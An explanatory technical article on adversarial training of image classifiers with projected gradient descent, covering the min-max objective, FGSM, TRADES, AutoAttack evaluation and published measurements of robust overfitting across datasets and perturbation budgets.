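# Robust overfitting and training instability in l-infinity adversarial training with projected gradient descent

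## How does adversarial training use the PGD attack?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. At every update, the procedure makes new altered copies of the training images against the current network, then trains the network on them. It usually makes these copies with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes every pixel a little, several times over, in whichever direction raises the network's loss. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) calls this form of training the de facto standard for robust networks. However, robustness on unseen images can peak partway through training and then decline (robust overfitting). Training against an attack that takes very little compute can suddenly collapse, leaving the network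 with almost no robustness to better attacks (catastrophic overfitting). When the permitted alterations are large, training can become unstable or teach the network nothing.

### Adversarial examples

The alterations can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by altering pixel values by no more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. They attributed this weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with weights w, adding δ (delta) to the input changes the output by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If each of n inputs moves by a small amount ε (epsilon) in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the output rises by εmn. The combined effect therefore grows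 with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε.

This is why papers so often limit how much the attack can change each pixel. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, commonly 8/255 (about 0.031) when pixel values range from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm of the perturbation δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is its largest absolute entry. The attack must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which confines the altered image to a box around the original.

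### An inner search and an outer update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, the min-max objective:

min over θ of E { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and E is the average over the data. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the alteration within the budget that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible.

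For each batch of images, adversarial training runs the PGD attack on every image for a fixed number of steps, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, updates the weights once and discards the altered images. A ten-step attack therefore needs ten gradient computations before the one used to update the weights. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, estimate that adversarial training usually takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

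The outer update treats the altered images as ordinary data, although the worst alteration depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem. If a single δ* solves the inner problem, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the plain loss at x + δ*, so there is no need to differentiate through the attack. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a real network's loss has kinks and the attack stops at local maxima. Mądry and colleagues replied that a local maximum can be regarded as the true maximum of some smaller region inside the box, so the update still lowers the worst loss in that region. This guarantee is weaker than the formula implies, because training lowers the loss only where the attack has searched and therefore depends on how well the attack finds high-loss points.

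They had some evidence that PGD searches the box well. For five images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but their final losses were similar, and none was much higher than the rest. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Later tests have qualified the conjecture, as the AutoAttack figures below show.

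### The PGD step

PGD starts from a random point δ₀ in the box and repeats one operation K times:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)), from −ε to +ε )

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It contains one number per pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The step size α (alpha) sets how far each pixel value moves in one step. Clipping, the "projection" in the attack's name, then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's nearest edge. Implementations also keep the altered image's values between 0 and 1. PGD-K means the attack with K steps, so PGD-10 takes ten.

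The sign may look like a crude shortcut, since it discards the size of the gradient, but it follows from the shape of the budget. Write g for the gradient at the current point. For a small further change d, the loss is approximately

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

and the step may change each pixel by at most α. No pixel's allowance depends on what the others do, so each product gᵢdᵢ can be maximised separately. The largest value of gᵢdᵢ is α|gᵢ|, at dᵢ = α when gᵢ is positive and dᵢ = −α when it is negative. The best step is therefore d = α · sign(g), and the linearised loss rises by α times the sum of all |gᵢ|. Under a limit on total Euclidean length the pixels would have to share one allowance, and the best step would then follow the gradient itself, with large moves for large entries.

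For example, suppose PGD perturbs three pixels with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. It starts from the clean image for simplicity, and the gradients keep their signs throughout.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | −0.004 | 0.00002 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Change after step 1 | +2/255 | −2/255 | +2/255 |
| Change after step 2 | +4/255 | −4/255 | +4/255 |
| Change after step 3 | +6/255 | −6/255 | +6/255 |
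| Change after step 4 | +8/255 | −8/255 | +8/255 |
| Step 5 before clipping | +10/255 | −10/255 | +10/255 |
| Step 5 after clipping | +8/255 | −8/255 | +8/255 |

A's gradient is 45,000 times as large as C's, yet all three pixels move equally and reach the edge after four steps. If the attack had followed the raw gradient, scaled so that A still moved 2/255 per step, B would have needed 900 steps to reach its edge and C 180,000. B and C add almost nothing to the loss in this toy case, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and thousands of small contributions can add up.

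With a random start, pixels reach the edge of the allowed range at different steps. If pixel B began at +3/255, it would need six steps to reach −8/255, and a pixel that began at +8/255 would need eight. A pixel reverses direction if its gradient changes sign along the way. PGD takes several steps to allow for these reversals, because the linear approximation holds only near the point where the attack computed it. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, likewise describe PGD as a series of locally linear problems. They also compared the sign step with a smoothed version and with the raw gradient, and found the sign step the most damaging attack even on training images, though they consider it partly responsible for robust overfitting.

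### The one-step case: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is PGD cut down to one step. It starts at the clean image and spends the whole budget at once:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For logistic regression, where the loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of its pixels, the FGSM alteration is exactly the worst one in the box. In an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with 98.4% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 1% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

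They also trained a deeper network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM loss, which raised its robust accuracy (the share of inputs it classifies correctly under attack) from 10.6% to 82.1% on MNIST. Training with random noise of the same size reached only 13.8%, since random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. However, all of these figures come from attacks with FGSM, which is a limited test. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pointed out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible alteration, and that an iterative version with smaller steps gives better results.

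A network trained with FGSM can fail completely against PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. It classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, more than the 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD-7. At small budgets, though, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM lands near the points PGD finds.

### TRADES

The most widely used variant of the objective is TRADES, from the same 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They split robust error, the share of inputs on which an attack within the budget can succeed, into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean images. The other, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the budget of a place where its answer changes. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

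L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the vector of the network's class probabilities, and β is a weight (the paper writes it as 1/λ). The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. Implementations usually measure that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) does.

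The inner search again uses PGD, but now to find the input whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction. At δ = 0 the two predictions agree, so the penalty is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the sign step would not move the input. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61%.

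### Two meanings of a "stronger" attack

Papers use the word "strength" for both the size of the adversary's budget and how well the adversary solves the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. They label a plot of accuracy against the budget as showing adversaries "of different strength", but elsewhere they call an adversary stronger when it solves the inner problem better.

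Let V(ε) be the true maximum of the loss within budget ε. Below, attack strength means how close the attack's loss comes to V(ε) at a fixed budget. More steps, a better step size, several random starts or a different loss function can all make an attack stronger. A larger budget raises V(ε), which makes the network's task harder. An attack can have a larger budget and still be weaker. For example, FGSM at 16/255 has twice the budget of PGD-20 at 8/255 but searches for the maximum far less well.

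Measurements on fixed networks show both effects. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, at a constant budget of 8/255, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The network's robustness did not change between tests, so the FGSM score overstated it. Raising the budget, by contrast, makes the task itself harder. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same set of attacks on one randomised classifier at two budgets and measured 47.97% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. No classifier can succeed at a budget above 0.5 because, as Mądry and colleagues noted, an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

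In adversarial training, moving from PGD-2 to PGD-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255 approximates the same objective more closely, whereas increasing the radius to 16/255 changes the objective.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Every point that PGD visits lies inside the box, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the maximum loss over the box. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a model that classifies an image correctly under PGD may still misclassify it under an alteration that PGD missed. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein report one case on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, where the two bounds are close, with a certificate guaranteeing 93.32% accuracy and the best attacks leaving 93.96%. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, they judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial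 training, so the estimate of robust accuracy there depends on the quality of the attack.

PGD-20 is a convenient test because it takes little enough compute to run repeatedly during training, and it uses more steps than the seven or ten common in training. But adding steps does not reliably make it stronger. When Zhang and colleagues increased the attack on their TRADES network from 20 steps to 1,000, robust accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Croce and Hein lowered the same network's robust accuracy to 53.08% with other attacks, so the PGD result had not converged to the true value.

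Croce and Hein gave two reasons why PGD stalls. First, with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations below the highest value available. Second, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. The sign step works even with very small gradients, as pixel C showed, but computer arithmetic eventually rounds them to exactly zero, leaving no sign to use. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published network whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel. Dividing its output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again.

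To fix the first fault, they proposed Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when progress slows, returning each time to the best point found so far. To fix the second, they devised the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. It divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. Changing the loss reduced robust accuracy more than changing the step rule did. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

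AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD on a targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. In 13 cases, the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Networks from plain PGD training lost comparatively little accuracy. The one from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the one from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) fell from 58% to 53.42%. Some other defences fell to zero, including one from 31.4%.

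AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had more than 120 defence models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and it listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. AutoAttack is too slow for following a network through training, since its two Auto-PGD parts alone can take 1,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 20 for PGD-20. Many studies therefore use PGD to monitor training and keep slower attacks for the final evaluation. Rebuffi and colleagues, for example, drew their training curves and chose their checkpoints with PGD-40, then evaluated the chosen network with attacks from AutoAttack and with MultiTargeted.

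AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robustness, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum standard for testing new defences. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity showed in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* how much measured robustness still depends on the search method, using a recent CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Auto-PGD left 70.28% robust accuracy with cross-entropy, 68.23% with the DLR loss and 67.29% in the targeted version, which took about seven times as long. Their own variant, which starts with cross-entropy and switches to the DLR loss after a few stabilising steps, reached 67.44% in the same time as the faster attacks. A three-point gap between two networks is therefore weak evidence of which is more robust, unless both were tested with the same attack at the same budget.

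## What is robust overfitting, and how large is it?

Robust overfitting is a decline in a network's robust accuracy on test images while its robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, with both measured under the same attack at the same budget. Rice and colleagues named the effect in 2020 and found it on every dataset they tried. Their main example repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. By then, the network correctly classified about 820 fewer of the 10,000 test images under attack.

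Ordinary image classifiers rarely behave this way. A network trained on clean images can fit its whole training set with little apparent harm to its accuracy on new images, so practitioners tend to train for as long as possible. Many also save the best checkpoint, which usually comes near the end of ordinary training but can come halfway through adversarial training.

### The 2020 experiments

Rice and colleagues used a pre-activation ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for most runs. For the main CIFAR-10 runs, they used a larger Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 (ten times as many channels per layer as the basic version). The training attack was PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255. Training lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed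 from the street, the learning rate started at 0.01.

Training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, takes a lot of computation, so they started with a robust ResNet-50 that another group had released. They continued its training at a learning rate of 0.001, using a five-step attack with a budget of 4/255.

| Dataset and training method | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Clean accuracy at best checkpoint (%) | Final clean accuracy (%) |
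|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.0 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 46.3 | 40.2 | 6.1 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| SVHN, PGD | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, PGD (4/255) | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

The best robust accuracy is the highest that any single checkpoint reached on the test set, while the final robust accuracy is an average over the last five epochs. Noise alone could therefore produce a gap between them. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, noise can't explain much of the gap, because the standard deviation of robust accuracy over the last five epochs was about 0.4 points or less. Robust accuracy fell by fewer points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the relative drop was larger, at nearly a quarter.

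The ImageNet figure of 22.8 points is much less certain. Robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3% at the best checkpoint before it fell, and the final average has a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points, which did not happen in the other runs in the table. Continued training clearly damaged this network, but the result is a poor estimate of how much robust overfitting to expect on ImageNet.

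In all the other runs, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%. Someone who tracked only clean accuracy, or only robust accuracy on the training images, would have thought the network was still improving. The decline shows up only in robust accuracy on images that the network has not trained on.

The FGSM run shows that robust overfitting does not require a multi-step training attack. Rice and colleagues had to reduce the FGSM step to 7/255 to prevent catastrophic overfitting, but the slower decline of robust overfitting still appeared. A stronger attack on the training images can detect catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

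They ran TRADES with two networks and two learning-rate schedules, and robust accuracy declined in three of the four combinations. The exception was the smaller network on the usual TRADES schedule, which lasts only 100 epochs. They suggested that the short schedule had stopped training before the decline could begin, and that the smaller network had less capacity to overfit.

### Early stopping

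The simplest response to robust overfitting is early stopping, which means measuring performance on separate images during training and keeping the checkpoint that did best. When Rice and colleagues applied it to plain PGD training, much of the apparent advantage of newer methods disappeared.

The 56.6% robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over PGD training, came from an early checkpoint. The released TRADES code stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning rate cut, and robust accuracy also peaked there in Rice and colleagues' own run. When they trained TRADES to the end of the longer schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. With the same architecture and PGD-20 test, plain PGD training reached 57.7% at its own best checkpoint. Under their own PGD-10 attack, which was slightly more effective than the 20-step attack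 in the TRADES code, plain PGD training scored 56.8% and TRADES scored 55.0%.

They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. Their detailed comparison is with TRADES, however, and later results are less favourable to plain PGD training. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At their best checkpoints, TRADES reached 53.60% under PGD-20 and plain PGD training reached 50.29%. Plain PGD training scored 45.86% at its final checkpoint, so early stopping closed 4.4 points of the 7.7-point gap to TRADES's best checkpoint. TRADES also led by 1.7 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower.

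The disagreement may come from the settings. Liu and colleagues used a smaller network than Rice and colleagues used for their TRADES comparison, a starting learning rate one-tenth as high, and a weight penalty seven times as large. In both studies, early stopping accounts for much of the difference between the methods, but whether it accounts for all of it seems to depend on how well each method was tuned.

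Choosing a checkpoint by its test score also gives it an unfair advantage, because the test images should not influence training decisions. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for the ResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score.

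A validation set of 1,000 images can place the peak roughly in the right part of training, because the decline after it is large and every checkpoint is evaluated on the same images. At an accuracy near 53%, a single measurement on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but much of that error cancels when two checkpoints are compared on the same images.

### Gentler learning-rate schedules

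On the CIFAR datasets, the decline began so soon after the first cut in the learning rate that the abruptness of the cut was an obvious suspect. Rice and colleagues tested four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18:

- small cuts of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- a straight-line decrease from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to 0
- a cyclic schedule that rises from 0 to 0.2 and then falls back to 0

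The smoother learning rate schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred, and each schedule had a lower peak robust accuracy than the one with abrupt cuts. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding overfitting because its best checkpoint was near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs lowered both its best and its final robust accuracy.

The decline may not appear if the training length is chosen well. With FGSM as the training attack and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, the final network reached 46.8%, about the same as the best checkpoint from the 200-epoch run in the table above. The network was undertrained with fewer epochs and overfitted with more. Choosing the length this way amounts to early stopping at a point fixed in advance, and finding that point still takes trial runs.

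They also adjusted the abrupt schedule. Moving the first cut to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave peaks between 52.6% and 53.1%, against 53.3% for a cut at epoch 100. Raising the starting learning rate to 0.5 lowered the peak to 49.0%. Only a deeper cut, to 0.006 instead of 0.01, raised the peak, to 54.0%. Robust overfitting followed in all these runs too, so tuning the schedule changed the peak more than it changed the overfitting afterward.

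### Wider networks and double descent

Ordinary deep networks only partly fit the classical statistical view that a network overfits because it is too flexible for the amount of data. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Very large networks can therefore do better than medium-sized ones, even though they can memorise the training set. Training for longer can also be seen as making a network more flexible, so double descent seems to predict that longer training eventually helps.

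Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 and observed double descent as width increased. Beyond a width factor of 5, the final robust accuracy kept improving up to the widest network their hardware could run. This improvement began well before the networks were wide enough to fit all the adversarially perturbed training images, whereas double descent in ordinary training is associated with the point where the network fits its whole training set.

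Wider networks still lost robust accuracy during training. It fell from 56.8% to 48.6% with a width factor of 10, and from 58.2% to 51.2% with a width factor of 20. Doubling the width therefore raised the peak by 1.4 points and the final value by 2.6. At every width, the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on test images had lower robust accuracy on training images than the final network did. Larger networks and longer training both make it easier to fit the training data, but they have opposite effects on robustness, so excess capacity alone cannot explain robust overfitting.

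### Weight penalties, altered images and extra data

Next, Rice and colleagues tried standard methods against overfitting on the ResNet-18. An l1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which pushes many of them towards zero. An l2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds their squares. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. The last method adds pseudo-labelled data, here 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

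The table gives the results for each method at its best setting.

| Method | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Final clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with 1,000 held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 81.8 |
| l1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 4.4 | 84.1 |
| l2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 | 8.8 | 84.3 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 2.1 | 83.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 2.8 | 76.7 |
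| Pseudo-labelled data | 59.8 | 52.9 | 6.9 | 77.0 |

For early stopping, the final columns refer to the checkpoint chosen with the held-out images. The fall for the l2 penalty is the difference between the best and final columns, because the original table misprints it as 55.2, which is the final robust error. A longer table in the appendix gives the correct difference of 8.8 points but lists the final robust accuracy as 48.6%, which would make the fall only 5.0 points. Either final accuracy is well below the 53.1% from early stopping.

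Neither weight penalty prevented robust overfitting without making the network fit the training data poorly. With a small penalty, robust accuracy still peaked and then declined. A penalty large enough to prevent the decline left robust accuracy similarly low on the training and test sets. The best settings were in between and still lost several points of robust accuracy.

Cutout reduced the decline more as the hidden patch grew, but even with the best patch, 14 pixels across, the final network was about two points below early stopping. With mixup, robust accuracy fluctuated but generally rose throughout training, so mixup largely stopped robust overfitting. However, it did not reach a higher robust accuracy, and it lowered clean accuracy considerably.

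Combining these methods with early stopping did not help much either. The "best" column shows each method's result at its best checkpoint. None of the penalties or image alterations beat plain training by more than 0.4 points in that column, which is about the ordinary variation between neighbouring epochs.

Pseudo-labelled data was the one clear improvement, with a best robust accuracy of 59.8%. Most of its 6.9-point fall reflects a lucky best epoch rather than a decline. Robust accuracy on the test set fluctuated over a range of almost ten points between epochs, even after robust accuracy on the training set had levelled off, but the smoothed curve was fairly flat. Early stopping was still useful because it avoided the bad epochs. Each epoch took twice as much computation as usual, since half of every batch came from the extra images.

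### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies find the same pattern with plain PGD training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then declined, though less sharply at small perturbation budgets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise reports a peak immediately after the first learning rate cut, for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 and tested with PGD-20.

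Liu and colleagues give the most detailed recent measurements. They trained a ResNet-18 for 120 epochs with PGD-10 at 8/255 and chose the best checkpoint by its PGD-20 score. They also tested the best and final checkpoints with AutoAttack.

| Dataset and training method | PGD-20, best to final (%) | Fall (points) | AutoAttack, best to final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 50.29 to 45.86 | 4.43 | 46.33 to 41.36 | 4.97 |
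| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.60 to 50.74 | 2.86 | 48.04 to 46.80 | 1.24 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 28.36 to 21.72 | 6.64 | 23.85 to 19.55 | 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 29.19 to 27.70 | 1.49 | 23.91 to 22.70 | 1.21 |
| SVHN, PGD | 59.01 to 52.35 | 6.66 | 43.02 to 38.66 | 4.36 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 59.50 to 57.04 | 2.46 | 46.59 to 44.87 | 1.72 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with plain PGD training, accuracy under PGD-20 falls by almost the same amount on CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in the 2020 results. The fall on CIFAR-10 is about half as large, but they used a smaller network, a shorter schedule and a larger weight penalty, so the difference does not show that robust overfitting has become milder.

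Unlike the 2020 tables, this comparison includes AutoAttack results. With plain PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, by 4.3 to 5.0 points, which suggests that the decline under PGD did not occur merely because PGD had become better at attacking the later checkpoints. TRADES lost much less, between 1.2 and 1.7 points, and some newer methods in the same comparison lost less than one point on CIFAR-10.

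Robust overfitting also remains an open theoretical problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) discusses it as part of the persistent difficulty of getting robustness to generalize from training data to new data. In practice, early stopping has become routine. For example, the benchmark protocol in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compares fast training methods by testing the network with PGD-10 on validation images after each of 100 epochs, selecting a checkpoint from those scores, and then running AutoAttack on the full test set. The resulting robust accuracy describes the selected checkpoint and does not show how much robustness the network would have lost by the last epoch.

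## How does robust overfitting change with the perturbation budget?

On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting is slight or absent at small perturbation budgets, grows as the budget rises, peaks at around 10/255 and then shrinks. Researchers usually measure it as the drop in robust test accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one. Any explanation of robust overfitting must account for both the growth and the later decline, but the decline is harder to interpret because training and testing methods differed between experiments.

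### Budgets up to 10/255

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10/255. They tested each network at the budget it was trained with and found no robust overfitting at small budgets but clear overfitting at large ones. They refer to the small and large budgets as "weak" and "strong" adversaries.

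Wei and colleagues ran a similar sweep in 2025, with the same type of network and budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Robust overfitting again became more severe as the budget grew. They describe it as less pronounced at 2/255, but not absent, so the two studies differ slightly at small budgets. The trend is expected, since training with a very small budget is close to ordinary training, which rarely overfits in this way.

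### The decline beyond 10/255

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, extended the range, going from ordinary training up to PGD-25 at 20/255 with the rest of the training setup fixed. The fall from best to final checkpoint grew at first, peaked at around 10/255 and then shrank. They presented this as a departure from the earlier belief that stronger attacks make robust overfitting worse, citing the 2022 sweep as an example of that belief.

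The two results are compatible. Yu and colleagues (2022) stopped at 10/255, just where the longer curve turns, and the sweep from 2/255 to 8/255 stopped even earlier. Both covered only the rising half. The following year, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, listed the rise and fall among the known behaviours of robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues also regard the contradiction as only apparent, and they trained further networks at 12/255 and 16/255 to examine it:

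| Training budget | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Fall as a share of the best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10.2 |

As the budget grows, the drop from the best robust accuracy shrinks in percentage points but hardly changes as a share of that best accuracy. A network that gets 31% of images right under attack has less accuracy to lose than one that gets 48% right, so some of the apparent improvement at large budgets may come from the lower starting point. The drops at 8/255 and 12/255 also differ by only 0.7 points, not much more than the ordinary variation between neighbouring epochs.

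There has been little independent replication. All four papers mainly used CIFAR-10 and a pre-activation ResNet-18 for these sweeps. The two papers led by Yu share several authors, and Yisen Wang of Peking University co-wrote both of the others.

### Testing at the training budget or at 8/255

A sweep can test each network at the budget it was trained on, or test all of them at one fixed budget, usually 8/255. Testing at the training budget follows the definition of robust overfitting, but the test becomes harder as that budget grows. A fixed budget keeps the test constant, but a network trained at 2/255 then faces a much stronger attack than it was trained on, and one trained at 16/255 faces a weaker one.

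Ordinary training, which has a perturbation budget of 0, shows how much the choice of test budget matters. Testing at 0 measures clean accuracy, which stays high. Tested at 8/255, an ordinary network gets almost every image wrong throughout training. Accuracy would not fall much in either test, but at 8/255 this is because the network has almost no robustness to lose.

Two further experiments measured robustness at a fixed budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues trained at 8/255 until the first cut in the learning rate, then raised the budget. They tested a weight-averaged network, whose weights are a running average of earlier weights from training. Yu and colleagues (2023) changed the budget only for training images with a low loss under attack, leaving the rest at the standard budget. The table shows accuracy under PGD-20 at the best and final checkpoints.

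| Altered training budget | Changed after the learning-rate cut: best to final (%) | Fall (points) | Changed for low-loss images only: best to final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50.75 to 41.30 | 9.45 |
| 4/255 | – | – | 51.09 to 41.38 | 9.71 |
| 8/255 | 55.05 to 47.60 | 7.45 | 51.96 to 43.56 | 8.40 |
| 10/255 | 56.63 to 50.63 | 6.00 | – | – |
| 12/255 | 57.09 to 53.13 | 3.96 | 54.80 to 49.99 | 4.81 |
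| 14/255 | 56.42 to 54.04 | 2.38 | – | – |
| 16/255 | 55.09 to 54.27 | 0.82 | 56.35 to 53.20 | 3.15 |
| 20/255 | – | – | 55.90 to 53.24 | 2.66 |
| 24/255 | – | – | 54.71 to 52.54 | 2.17 |

Neither experiment reproduces the rising half of the curve. The first starts at 8/255. In the second, the high-loss images are still attacked when the budget is 0, so the network overfits heavily even at that setting.

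The drops under AutoAttack also shrink, from 6.06 to 1.05 points in the first experiment and from 8.56 to 2.23 in the second, so the pattern is not limited to PGD-20. The second experiment's results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.3 points under PGD-20. Yu and colleagues (2023) write that almost no robust overfitting remains above a threshold such as 16/255, which somewhat overstates the result, since drops of between two and three points remain.

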